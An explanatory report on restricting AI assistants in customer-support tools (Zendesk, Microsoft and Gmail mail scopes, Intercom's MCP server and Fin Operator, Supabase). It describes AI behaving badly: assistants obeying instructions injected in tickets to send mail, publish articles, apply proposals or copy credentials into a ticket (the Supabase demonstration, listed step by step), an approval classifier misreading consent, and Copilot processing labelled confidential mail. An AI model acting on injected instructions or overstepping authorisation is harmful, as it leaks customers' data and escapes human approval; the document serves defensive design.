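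Permissions can change between copies. Suppose the connector copies ticket 4182 at 10:00, when it belongs to the billing team. At 10:02 the team lead moves it to a private fraud group. At 10:05 Maya asks Copilot which customers paid twice in September. Zendesk would no longer show her the ticket, but the index still has the 10:00 version and may still list the billing team as its readers. The index could stay out of date until 10:15, or until the next day if only the full pass picks up the change of group. The worst case would be a pass that copied the fraud team's new notes but kept the old list of readers.

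A company that builds its own search can close this gap by checking each result when someone searches. The index supplies the numbers of possibly relevant tickets, and the server requests each ticket from Zendesk with Maya's token. It drops any ticket that Zendesk won't return. The server must do this before the model receives a title or an extract, because either could reveal what the ticket is about. The extra requests make searches slower, but the server needs them only for the few results it would otherwise show.

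Saved summaries need the same treatment. An administrator's summary of everything known about a customer may include the lawyers' suspicion. Saving it under the customer's name and showing it to Maya the next day would bypass the limits of her role. The server should record which tickets and notes went into each summary and show it only to people who may open all of them. If Maya may open only some, the server should make a new summary from those. It should also make a new summary after anyone redacts a comment, because the old one may repeat the deleted text.

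Attachments arrive as links inside comments. Zendesk has a separate scope for viewing the files, "ticket_attachments:read", which an administrator can leave out if the assistant doesn't need them. But if the account doesn't require a sign-in for attachments, the link alone may be enough to open the file. The server should remove links the assistant doesn't need and fetch the remaining files itself, after checking that Maya is still allowed to open the ticket. Zendesk also warns that some links lead to outside servers, and that a program following them should not send its Zendesk credentials there.

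### Zendesk's own MCP server

By November 2026, Zendesk had launched its own MCP connector for Microsoft's assistants. Earlier that year, on 30 April, Zendesk (2026) announced early access to an MCP service that answers customers inside ChatGPT from help-centre articles. On 10 June, Zendesk (2026) announced an MCP client that lets Zendesk call other companies' tools, for example to look up a task in Asana.

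Zendesk had also promised a general server that would give outside assistants access to tickets and customer data, with early access in summer 2026, according to TechRadar's *Zendesk becomes the latest to adopt MCP to futureproof customers*. On 3 September, tldv (2026), a company that sells its own MCP server for meeting recordings, did not find the server on Zendesk's early-access page, but found two undocumented MCP services on a new trial account, both advertising read and write scopes. It never logged in to either, so it did not learn what they could do.

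In the meantime, companies used third-party servers or built their own. For example, *Zendesk Tickets MCP*, hosted on a Singapore government site, lets Claude find, read, tag and annotate tickets and draft replies. tldv reported that some open-source servers apply each user's own Zendesk permissions, while others use one shared key.

On 12 November, Zendesk introduced Zendesk Bridge, a layer for connecting outside assistants. It lets administrators choose what information each assistant can access and which actions it can take. A week later, Zendesk announced the connector for Microsoft 365 Copilot and for agents that companies build in Microsoft Copilot Studio. The connector lets Copilot and these agents use Zendesk's knowledge and "service context" and take permitted actions, within each user's existing permissions.

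The announcement refers to "selected" capabilities without listing the tools or the fields they return, so a buyer can't tell whether notes and replies have separate tools, or whether an administrator can withhold internal notes from an assistant whose user may read them. A buyer can easily check both on a test account by reading the connector's tool list and then asking the assistant about a ticket with a distinctive phrase in an internal note.

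## Microsoft 365 and Gmail: separating drafts from sent mail

Zendesk has no draft state for comments, but mail programs keep unsent emails in a Drafts folder. A mail provider can therefore offer separate permissions for writing drafts and sending them, as Microsoft does but Google doesn't.

Suppose Maya's company also answers billing questions from a shared mailbox, billing@example.com, which the whole billing team can open. The customer who paid twice writes there too. Maya wants the assistant to read the message and leave a reply in Drafts for her to check and send.

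### Microsoft's mail permissions

Programs reach Microsoft 365 mailboxes through Microsoft Graph, a common interface to the data in Microsoft's services. Microsoft's permissions reference has four main entries for mail:

- Mail.ReadBasic lets a program read a message's properties, such as its sender and subject, but not its body, preview or attachments.
- Mail.Read lets it read whole messages.
- Mail.ReadWrite lets it create, read, update and delete mail, but "does not include permission to send mail".
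- Mail.Send lets it send mail and save a copy in Sent Items, even without Mail.ReadWrite.

Each permission has a version ending in ".Shared" for mailboxes that other people have shared with the user. To save a draft in the billing mailbox, the assistant needs Mail.ReadWrite.Shared. That permission also covers Maya's own mailbox, so the assistant could read her messages to the personnel department. To limit the assistant to billing mail, the company must check the mailbox named in each API call.

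The company should withhold both Mail.Send and Mail.Send.Shared. If it withholds only Mail.Send.Shared, the assistant can still email the customer from Maya's own address.

Most of these permissions also come in an "application" form, which works without a signed-in user. It covers every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it, so a program with the application form of Mail.Send can send mail as any employee. An administrator has to approve the application form, but Microsoft doesn't require this for the delegated form, so Maya could allow the assistant to send mail unless her company's settings prevent it.

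Mail.ReadWrite lets the assistant delete the customer's message as well as draft a reply. *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite.Shared*, an entry in a third-party catalogue of Microsoft's permissions, describes a separate permission that covers editing mail that is no longer a draft. This suggests that Microsoft now treats changing received or sent mail as a separate power. A drafting assistant also doesn't need MailboxSettings.ReadWrite. Microsoft says this permission doesn't include sending either, but the assistant could use it to create an inbox rule that forwards mail to an outside address, which has much the same effect.

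At least one connector between AI assistants and Outlook separates drafting from sending, as a support desk would want. According to its documentation, Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the connector creates drafts with Mail.ReadWrite and never requests Mail.Send, so the user has to send each draft from Outlook. If an injected instruction made the assistant try to send a message, the connector's token would not permit it.

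### Google's mail scopes

Google's scope "gmail.readonly" lets a program view messages and settings, and "gmail.send" lets it send mail. Drafts come under "gmail.compose", which Google describes as "Manage drafts and send emails". No scope in Google's list covers drafts alone. Nylas, which connects other companies' applications to mailboxes, lists "gmail.compose" as the scope it requests for drafts and says it also works for sending.

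| Provider | Permission | Reads mail? | Creates a draft? | Sends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Mail.ReadBasic | Properties only | No | No |
| Microsoft | Mail.Read | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Mail.Send | No | No | Yes |
| Google | gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No |
| Google | gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes |
| Google | gmail.send | No | No | Yes |

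An assistant that reads mail and saves drafts needs `Mail.ReadWrite` at Microsoft, or `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` at Google. Microsoft's permission also lets the assistant delete the customer's message, which Google's pair doesn't, but only Google's pair lets it send a reply. Microsoft's arrangement is safer for a support desk, because staff can often recover a deleted message but can't recall a sent one.

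Google also sorts its scopes by sensitivity, but its ranking is a poor guide to what an assistant might do wrong. The ranking is designed to protect the contents of the mailbox, and a support team also has to worry about the emails an assistant sends. Google classes "gmail.send" as "sensitive" and puts "gmail.readonly" and "gmail.compose" in the stricter "restricted" class. A company that stores data from restricted scopes on its servers must pass a security assessment.

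Google lists no scope specifically for shared mailboxes. Maya's company could make billing@example.com a separate account and let the assistant's server sign in to it. That account would have the drawbacks of a service account, so the server would have to check which employee was asking and record the name.

### Exposing only a draft tool

Since Google has no scope for drafts alone, the company has to impose the limit itself. It can put a small server between the assistant and Gmail, similar to the one for Zendesk:

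1. An administrator connects the server to the billing account with "gmail.readonly" and "gmail.compose". The server keeps the token.
2. The server offers the model two tools. One reads a conversation. The other takes a conversation's identifier and the text of a reply, and saves a draft.
3. The server fills in the recipient from its own record of the customer's address, so the model can't choose one.
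4. Maya opens the draft in Gmail, checks it and presses Send.

The assistant has no tool for sending the reply, even if an injected instruction tells it to. But the server's token still permits sending, so Google would accept a send request from the server. The company is therefore trusting the server's code, everyone who can change it, and the place where the server stores the token.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats servers of this kind as potentially hostile because they can use the full scope of the credentials they hold. Even with an honest supplier, a developer might add a general tool for calling any Gmail function to save work, or an update might add a send tool that nobody at the company notices. A thief who copies the token can use it without any of the server's tools. And if the assistant can operate a browser in which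 Maya is signed in to Gmail, it can press Send there.

The company can split the server in two so that it doesn't have to trust either half with both permissions. One half reads mail with "gmail.readonly", and the other saves drafts with "gmail.compose". Someone who takes over the drafting half can send messages but can't read customers' mail.

Another option is a gateway, a program that holds the token and passes on only approved requests. Apidog's *Gmail API*, a third-party copy of Google's list of methods, lists separate web addresses for creating and sending a draft. The gateway can accept requests to the first address and block every address that sends mail. The company still has to trust the gateway, but the gateway's rules are short enough for an administrator to read. The strictest option, as with Zendesk, is to grant only "gmail.readonly" and have Maya paste in the text herself.

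A server that has Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission but not Mail.Send can't send mail, even if its code is faulty. But an intermediary may require more permissions than the mail provider does. Nylas needs both Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send to send mail through its service, although Microsoft requires only Mail.Send. A buyer should check which permissions a product requests as well as which tools it offers.

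### Approving one exact message

Maya can approve a reply by opening the draft in her mail program and pressing Send. Some companies will want her to do it in the chat window instead, and then the server needs its own way to ensure that the customer receives exactly what she approved. It could work like this:

1. The server makes a fixed copy of the draft, with its sender, recipients, subject, text and attachments. It calculates a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if any part of the message changes.
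2. The chat window displays the fixed copy to Maya. The host software takes it straight from the server, so the model can't summarise it or leave anything out.
3. Maya presses a button marked "Send". The server records her approval with the draft's identifier and the hash.
4. A send tool receives the draft's identifier. The server calculates the hash of the draft as it now stands and compares it with the approved one.
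5. If they match, the server sends the fixed copy and marks the approval as used. If they differ, it cancels the approval, and Maya has to review the new version.

The record of her approval might contain:

```json
{
  "draft": "D-917",
  "content_hash": "sha256:7b1e...",
  "approved_by": "maya@example.com",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T10:05:00Z",
  "used": false
}
```

The send tool takes only the draft's identifier, "D-917". If it also accepted text or an address, an injected instruction could make the assistant change the message after Maya had approved it. The server rejects the request if she hasn't approved the draft with that identifier.

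If the server had Gmail send the draft in the mailbox instead of the fixed copy, a colleague could edit the draft just after the check, and the customer would receive the edited version. Because the fixed copy is complete, the program that sends it needs only gmail.send or Mail.Send, neither of which lets it read the mailbox. The program can also limit how many messages it sends and to whom.

Maya needs to see the full addresses, including Cc and Bcc, because a familiar display name can hide an unfamiliar address. She also needs the whole text, including the quoted messages underneath. Suppose the team lead forwarded the customer's email to her with a remark about offering a month's credit. If the assistant drafts its reply in that conversation, the quoted text may include the remark, and Maya won't see it if the preview stops after ten lines. She should also be able to open each attachment,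 since the name "invoice-september.pdf" doesn't show whose invoice it is.

Clicking a button is safer than typing "send it" in the chat. The click identifies one version of one draft and goes to the server without passing through the model. If Maya types "send it", the model has to infer which draft she means and whether she has seen the latest changes. She might type it after the assistant has prepared replies to two customers, or after it has added a sentence she hasn't read.

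Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides some evidence that models misjudge this kind of consent. In auto mode, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code uses a separate model, called a classifier, to decide whether an action may go ahead. In a test on 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as consent to overwrite the project's history. The sample is small, but "send it" could be misread in the same way.

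A typed command can be as sound as a button if the host software handles it. For example, the host could show Maya the fixed copy with a short code and accept her approval only if she types that code, so the model would not have to interpret her reply.

### Approval fatigue

An approval protects the customer only if the person reads the message first. Approval fatigue is the habit of clicking through such requests, as people do with consent screens. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic published the figure in an article on auto mode, without giving the number of users, the period or the method. The article introduces a product that replaces most of those prompts, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasise their weakness.

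A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful person will approve at least 97. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports an approval rate of 97% and says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. The same people were evidently willing to refuse when they had a plan to consider.

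An experiment in the August article is better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than in their own projects.

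These results may not carry over to customer replies. A programmer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, many for technical commands that are tedious to check. Maya reads a message in ordinary language, on a subject she knows, that will go out in her team's name. In that respect a reply is more like a plan than a command. But an error in a reply can be harder to notice than a dangerous command. A draft that quotes the wrong customer's invoice number may read well, and Maya may have eighty replies to check that day.

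With the staff's knowledge, a support desk can test its review process by occasionally adding a draft with a deliberate mistake to the review queue, blocking it from being sent, and counting how many people catch the mistake. It can also reduce the number of approval requests by asking only when a message is about to leave the company. If the assistant asks Maya before reading each message and before saving each draft, she will have clicked "Approve" several times before she reaches the decision that affects the customer.

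Some vendors are reducing approval requests by removing the person from most decisions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. The published test results cover Claude Code, so they don't show how often the check would stop a bad email.

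### The Copilot label fault

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot affected the Drafts and Sent Items folders. Companies can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email, and a data loss prevention (DLP) policy can stop Copilot from using anything with that label. Microsoft says that under such a policy, a labelled item can still appear in Copilot's citations, but Copilot doesn't access or use its content.

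Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes service advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, in which Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Drafts and Sent Items folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

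In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that a user had written and that were in their own Drafts and Sent Items. The company said that this "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the content. According to TechInformed, public copies of the advisory didn't disclose when the defect was introduced, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

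Microsoft's reply addresses what a user may see, but the protection failed to enforce the companies' policies on what the assistant may process. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* makes the same criticism. In the earlier formula, Copilot stayed within the user's rights, R, but exceeded the organisation's ceiling, C.

The difference matters even if no other employee sees the email. Suppose Maya has emailed the company's lawyers about the customer who paid twice, and labelled the message "Confidential". She is entitled to read it, but if she asks Copilot to summarise the customer's case and pastes the summary into a reply, the customer may learn what she told the lawyers. The company had set the policy to keep that material out of the summary.

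The Office 365 for IT Pros article describes a test of the policy, run after the fix had reached the writer's organisation. He sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. A support desk that plants test phrases in tickets can also plant them in every mail folder, including Drafts and Sent Items.

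This policy applies to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, so it may not protect a company that uses another assistant. An outside assistant with Mail.Read requests messages through Microsoft Graph. The server between that assistant and the mailbox should therefore check each message's label itself and withhold confidential messages from the model.

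## Intercom: an assistant that can write notes but has no tool to reply

A company that wants an assistant to draft Gmail messages but not send them has to run its own server and leave out the send tool. Intercom, which makes software for answering customers by chat and email, runs a server without a reply tool for the companies that use it. Intercom's guide to the server, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, listed 16 tools on 1 December 2026. One adds an internal note to a conversation but, according to the guide, "cannot send customer-visible replies". None of the other 15 sends a reply either.

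Suppose Maya's company uses Intercom instead of Zendesk. The assistant reads the complaint about the double charge and leaves a suggested answer as a note, and Maya sends the reply herself.

### Sorting the tools by effect

Twelve of the 16 tools only read. The table sorts all of them by what they can change and who can see the result.

| Effect | Tools |
|---|---|
| Read conversations, customers and companies | `search`, `fetch`, `search_conversations`, `get_conversation`, `search_contacts`, `get_contact`, `list_companies`, `get_company` |
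| Read help articles and settings | `list_articles`, `search_articles`, `get_article`, `list_audiences` |
| Write something only staff can see | `add_internal_note`; `create_article`, if it saves a draft |
| Write something the public can see | `create_article` and `update_article`, if the article is published |
| Send text to Intercom | `submit_mcp_feedback` |

Even without a reply tool, the assistant can reach customers through the article tools. `create_article` saves a draft unless the call specifies publication, but `update_article` keeps an article's current status by default, so a change to a published article presumably appears in the help centre at once. The customer's message could contain an injected instruction to add the team lead's remark about a month's credit to a public article, where the customer could read it.

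Both tools also control whether Fin, Intercom's AI agent for answering customers, may use an article. Fin could therefore give a wrong refund rule from an article to people who never open the help centre. A billing team does not need to edit articles through its chat assistant, so the company should withhold both tools.

`submit_mcp_feedback` lets the assistant report problems with the server without being asked, in up to 4,000 characters. Intercom asks clients not to include customer data, conversation contents or secrets, but a model might include them anyway. Intercom already stores the company's conversations, so the larger risk is that a report includes text from other systems, such as an email the assistant read in the same session.

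An administrator should also confirm which server the assistant is using. AWS lists tools for replying and sending messages as typical of Intercom's server, but Intercom's own list has neither. Glama's *reply_conversation* describes a third-party server that lets an assistant post a reply to the customer. Intercom's *Fin Agent API MCP server* describes another Intercom server, which lets a company's programs start Fin procedures such as refunds. The reliable way to check is to connect with a test program, such as the MCP Inspector that Intercom recommends, and read the list of tools the server returns.

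### What the assistant can read

`get_conversation` almost certainly returns internal notes. Intercom describes the result as including all "conversation parts", and its *Example Conversation Part Object*, an older reference, lists notes as one type of part. Intercom's *Retrieve a conversation* says the API call of that name returns every part, up to the 500 most recent. The guide to the MCP server also tells users to call `get_conversation` to see the updated thread after adding a note. Putting a test phrase in a note, as suggested for Zendesk, would show whether the tool returns notes.

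As in Zendesk, the lawyers should keep their suspicion out of the internal notes. For ordinary notes, Intercom's API, unlike Zendesk's, lets a program retrieving a conversation include or exclude particular types of part, according to Intercom's *Conversation Part*. A company that builds its own server could therefore request the customer's messages without the notes. The request should list the types to include instead of excluding "note", because a note that reopens a snoozed conversation has a different type, "note_and_unsnooze". Intercom documents no such option for its hosted tool, which takes only the conversation's identifier.

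Intercom's *OAuth Scopes* explains that an app can reach only the conversations open to the staff member who installed it. If an administrator narrows that person's access, the app's access narrows immediately. The default is access to all conversations, so unless Maya's company has changed it, her assistant can search every team's conversations, with up to 150 results per page.

Intercom describes this limit for conversations but not for customer profiles. `get_contact` returns a customer's location and all custom attributes, so an API key stored in one of them would enter the model's context. If the company removed `get_contact`, the assistant could still get the same kind of record by calling `fetch` with a contact's identifier. The company would have to withhold both tools or filter the server's output before it reaches the model.

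### The permission behind the note tool

The note tool needs a permission called "Write conversations". Intercom's list of scopes describes what it allows as "Reply to, mark as read and close conversations". Intercom's *Reply to a conversation* shows why notes and replies share a permission: a program sends both to the same web address. Intercom's *Admin Reply on ticket* describes the field that tells them apart, "message_type". A request to add a note to a ticket might look like this, with invented values:

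```json
{
  "message_type": "note",
  "type": "admin",
  "admin_id": "3156780",
  "body": "Suggested reply: We have refunded the second payment."
}
```

If the program changed "note" to "comment", the customer would receive the text, except on internal tickets that staff haven't shared with the customer, where the API doesn't support comments.

The MCP tool accepts a conversation and the text of a note, but has no parameter that would turn the note into a reply, so an injected instruction can't make this tool write to the customer. The token the tool uses has broader permissions, as the next table shows.

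| Action | Assistant with Intercom's 16 tools | Program using the API with the same permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Add an internal note | Yes | Yes |
| Reply to the customer | No | Yes |
| Close a conversation | No | Yes |
| Publish an article | Yes | Yes |
| Delete an article | No | Yes |
| List internal side conversations | No | Yes |

Side conversations are internal threads that staff start inside a customer's conversation. Intercom's *List side conversations* requires only the permission to read conversations, which the assistant's connection already has.

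Intercom could narrow the permission for articles without removing a tool. The server requests "Read and write articles", which includes deletion, although Intercom also offers "Create and update articles", which doesn't. Intercom lists no permission that covers only notes, so until it adds one, the separation between drafting and sending depends on the server's code.

Intercom can also change that code. In early May 2026, Intercom's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* listed two permissions and only six tools, all for reading. Seven months later the server had ten more tools, plus a separate group for Intercom's internal AI agent. If Intercom added a reply tool, existing connections would already have the "Write conversations" permission, so staff might not have to approve anything new. A company that relies on the absence of a reply tool should block any tool it hasn't reviewed, or at least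 compare the tool list with a saved copy every week.

### OAuth and bearer tokens

A client can connect to Intercom's server through OAuth or with a bearer token, an Intercom API token that someone pastes into the client's settings.

| | OAuth | Bearer token |
|---|---|---|
| Whose name appears on a note | The staff member who authorised the connection | The staff member the token belongs to |
| Consent page | Yes | No |
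| How to add a missing permission | Disconnect and reconnect | Add it to the app that the token belongs to |
| Tools for Intercom's internal AI agent | Yes, if the staff member may use it | No |

Anyone who steals the bearer token can use it to send replies directly through Intercom's API. The assistant could also do this if it can run commands on Maya's computer, as programming assistants can. Intercom's sample configuration puts the token in the client's settings, so an injected instruction could make the assistant read the token and call the reply address.

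With OAuth, the risk depends on which token the thief gets. On Intercom's authorization screen, Maya grants access to the MCP server, which then returns her to her client. If the client's token works only at the MCP server, a thief who copies it gets the same tools as the assistant, but not the wider permissions, which stay with Intercom's server. Intercom's guide doesn't cover whether the API also accepts the client's token, so an administrator should try that token with the API on a test conversation.

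OAuth also fits delegated access better, because each staff member authorises a separate connection. A bearer token shared by the whole billing team has the drawbacks of a service account, and every note appears under the same person's name. For a private app, Intercom applies the access of whoever installed it or last regenerated its token. An administrator who replaces an expired token could therefore accidentally widen the whole team's access.

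A bearer token has one advantage, which is that the company can leave out permissions. If the company's app lacks "Write conversations", the note tool returns an error, and a stolen token can't send replies. The OAuth consent page offers only "Allow" and "Cancel", so Maya can't accept the reading tools and refuse the article tools.

When Intercom adds a tool that needs a new permission, older OAuth connections return an error until the staff member disconnects and reconnects. Maya's existing connection therefore can't gain new powers without her noticing. But if she reconnects to get the note tool, she also approves article editing and the use of Intercom's internal agent. For conversations, the consent page lists only viewing them and adding internal notes. This matches what the tools can do, but the permission also allows replies.

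Under either method, the assistant can't choose another author for a note. Intercom puts Maya's name on it, so a colleague may assume she wrote or checked it. Intercom's API marks parts that a program created, which helps an auditor, but a colleague reading the conversation may not see that mark. The company should begin each of these notes with a label such as "AI draft, not checked".

The label also helps if the assistant copies part of an injected instruction into the note. The next assistant to read the conversation would find that text under a staff member's name and might give it more weight than the customer's original message.

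### Fin Operator and the missing click

Fin Operator is Intercom's AI agent for staff who manage customer support. It analyses conversations, edits help articles and changes the rules that Fin follows. VentureBeat's *Intercom, now called Fin, launches an AI agent* reported its launch in May 2026, two days after Intercom renamed itself Fin. Brian Donohue, the company's vice president of product, said, "Nothing goes live until a human clicks apply."

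Andrews, in *Fin Operator explained*, describes the sequence in Intercom's own app:

1. A staff member asks for a change, and Operator prepares a proposal.
2. The app displays what the proposal would add, remove or alter.
3. The staff member edits, approves or rejects it.
4. If the staff member approves, the change goes live.

Intercom saves new articles as drafts even after approval, and a staff member has to publish them from the knowledge hub.

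Because the MCP server includes Operator, an outside assistant can follow the same steps with five tools. `send_operator_message` sends the request, `get_operator_response` retrieves the answer and `get_proposal_details` shows the proposed changes. The assistant can then call `reject_proposals` to discard them or `apply_proposals` to apply them to the company's live configuration.

The model can therefore apply a proposal itself. Intercom requires an OAuth connection and runs the tools with Maya's permissions, but its guide to the server describes no check that she saw the proposal or agreed to it. Unless Intercom adds one, the promised human click depends on the client asking her before it runs the tool.

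Many clients ask the user for approval before running a tool, and MCP lets a server label a tool as destructive to show that approval is needed. But Katana MCP's *ADR-0015*, a design record from a small project, describes the label as advisory. *Tools*, a document from another small project called backtrader-mcp, calls such labels "hints, not authorization". The backtrader-mcp software refuses to apply a change without an approval record from a separate program on the user's computer.

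Pimcore's *HITL Proposals* describes a similar safeguard in software for managing product data and websites. The model can submit a proposal, but the approval comes from the user's browser. The server then fetches the stored proposal, checks permissions and saves the change. If Intercom required this kind of approval, an injected instruction could still lead the assistant to make a bad proposal, but the assistant couldn't apply it.

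A bad proposal can do more harm than a bad reply. If Maya's assistant applied a new refund rule that was wrong to Fin, Fin could repeat the mistake to every customer who asked about refunds.

Operator may also offer a way around the missing reply tool. Andrews writes that Operator can reply to a whole set of conversations in response to one request, but according to Intercom's FAQ, it can't respond to customers directly. The two pages may describe different features, and neither establishes whether bulk replies work over MCP. A company should test this with invented customers before it treats Intercom's server as unable to send.

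Intercom gives all staff access to Operator by default in workspaces that have it. An administrator can remove Maya's access in the staff settings, but she then loses Operator in Intercom's own app too. If the assistant's client lets the administrator block individual tools, it is better to block `apply_proposals` and let Maya approve changes in the app. Blocking `send_operator_message` as well would stop the assistant from sending bulk replies through Operator, if that is possible.

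### Maya's draft as an internal note

With the article and Operator tools blocked, Maya's request could go like this:

1. Maya pastes the ticket's web address from Intercom's inbox into the chat and asks for a reply. The number on the screen, 4182, won't do, because Intercom's tools use a different identifier.
2. The assistant calls `get_conversation` and receives the customer's messages and the two internal notes.
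3. It calls `add_internal_note` with a suggested reply.
4. Maya opens the ticket and checks the suggestion against the payment record.
5. She copies the text into the reply box, makes any changes and sends it.

If copying a draft into the reply box takes fifteen seconds and Maya sends eighty replies a day, she spends twenty minutes a day copying. A draft already in the reply box would save her that time, though she would still need to read it.

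Copying the draft also doesn't ensure that Maya reads it. If the assistant wrote that the company had refunded the payment when it had only started the refund, Maya could paste the false sentence into her reply without noticing. Tying approval to an exact text, as described earlier for email, wouldn't catch that mistake either.

The extra step also creates errors. Maya might paste the text into another customer's conversation, or copy the whole note when only part of it was for the customer. For example, the assistant might add a line explaining that it left out the month's credit because the customer hadn't threatened to leave. That line is useful to Maya but would be embarrassing if she copied it into the reply. The assistant should put its explanations in the chat, so that the note contains only the label and the suggested text.

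Old suggestions can mislead people too. If Maya corrects the refund amount before sending, the ticket holds both her reply and the assistant's note with the wrong figure. A colleague or another assistant might later rely on that note. Maya should delete it if Intercom lets her, or add another note saying it is out of date.

A note has few advantages over text in the chat window for someone who drafts and sends her own replies. She has to copy the text either way, and a chat draft needs no permission to write in Intercom. A note is more useful when one person requests the draft and another sends it, for example when Maya prepares an answer at the end of her shift and a colleague checks the refund the next morning.

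## Supabase and Salesloft Drift: keeping credentials out of reach

An assistant can expose credentials from three places. The records it reads may contain them, for example when a customer pastes an API key into a ticket. The assistant's connection to the support tool uses a credential, which may give access to far more than the assistant needs. And a vendor may store connection tokens for hundreds of companies, so one theft can affect them all.

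In July 2025, researchers showed how an assistant could copy credentials from a database into a support ticket. The next month, thieves used a chat vendor's tokens to export support cases from many companies and search them for more credentials.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides databases for other companies' applications. Researchers at General Analysis built a small support system on a Supabase database, with tables for tickets and messages and a private table of keys to other services, called `integration_tokens`. A developer worked on the system in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, which reached the database through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the main steps:

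1. An attacker posing as a customer files a ticket that contains an injected instruction.
2. The developer asks the assistant to list the latest tickets.
3. The assistant reads the ticket, follows the instruction and queries the private table.
4. It adds the contents of that table to the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker opens the ticket as any customer would and reads the keys.

This was a demonstration, although *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, calls it an incident. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), there had been no reported case of a customer losing data through MCP.

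### Why row-level security did not apply

Row-level security is a database feature that decides, row by row, what each user may read or change. An administrator writes the rule once, and the database applies it to every query. A rule for customers might look like this:

```sql
create policy "customers read their own tickets"
on support_tickets for select
using (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

Here `auth.uid()` is the signed-in user's identifier. If a customer's program requests the whole ticket table, the database returns only the rows with that customer's identifier. Support staff in the demonstration were also restricted, and could see only tickets assigned to them or their team, according to Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks*, which retells the case.

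The developer's assistant connected as `service_role`, a database role exempt from these rules. Supabase is right to object that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which "remain[s] fully enforced", and it acknowledges that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. But that doesn't help the company whose keys leak, because the rules limited customers and support staff but not the assistant, the one program that was reading strangers' messages.

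### Which single change would have stopped the leak

The assistant needed to read only two tables to list the latest tickets, but it could also read the rest of the database and write messages that customers would see. Removing either excess permission would have stopped the leak, but each change leaves a different risk.

| Single change | Do the keys reach the attacker? | What could still go wrong |
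|---|---|---|
| Connect with a support employee's rights | No, because support staff can't read the private table | The assistant could copy other customers' tickets into the attacker's ticket |
| Block the private table | No | The assistant could copy any other table |
| Remove write access | Not through the ticket | The keys would still enter the assistant's context |

A user-level connection helps only if the user's own rights are narrow. The user in the demonstration was a developer, who might well be allowed to read the private table. With that developer's full rights, the assistant could still have leaked the keys.

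Blocking the private table works no matter who is asking, and it doesn't limit what a support assistant can usefully do. As with the ticket fields in Zendesk, though, an allowlist is safer than a blocklist.

Willison favours removing write access, because that is how the data reached the attacker. He still considers the risk of a read-only connection enormous. If the same session includes a tool that sends email or opens web addresses, an injected instruction can make the assistant send the keys out through that tool.

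A company could also let the assistant write until it reads its first ticket, then withdraw the dangerous tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that if the software permanently revokes every tool an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, an injection can't leak anything that the task itself wouldn't have disclosed. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent gives up its send tool too late, after reading an untrusted email and then a secret, so an injected instruction can send the secret first.

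The proof assumes that the agent follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted, and that each injection triggers only one call. The assistant in the Supabase demonstration chose its calls as it went and made two, so the proof doesn't cover it. Removing its database tool after the first read would still have stopped the leak, but the developer would have had to start a new session to ask a follow-up question about the data.

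A better starting point for a support desk is to avoid general database tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) criticises official servers that accept arbitrary queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and recommends tools built for particular uses. If Maya's assistant has a tool that accepts only a ticket number, the model cannot name the private table. *Systematization of Knowledge* notes that no ordinary support task would touch that table, so the query was a warning sign. An alert would probably have come too late, since the assistant needed only one more call to publish the keys.

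Tansive, a project that makes software for limiting AI agents, replayed the attack under such limits and reported that its product blocked it. This is one replay by the product's own developer, but the result is expected given the permissions.

### Supabase's reply and its current settings

In an online discussion of the demonstration, a Supabase engineer complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting security flaws or answered the company's messages. The engineer also said that Supabase had recently begun to wrap query results in warnings not to follow any instructions in the data, and that the published attack no longer worked.

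Supabase was more cautious in its reply of September 2025, saying that the warnings, and experiments with classifiers to detect dangerous content, "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". It accepted that anyone who connects an AI agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak, but argued that the problem affects any tool a language model can call, not just MCP. Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, the real data of a running service.

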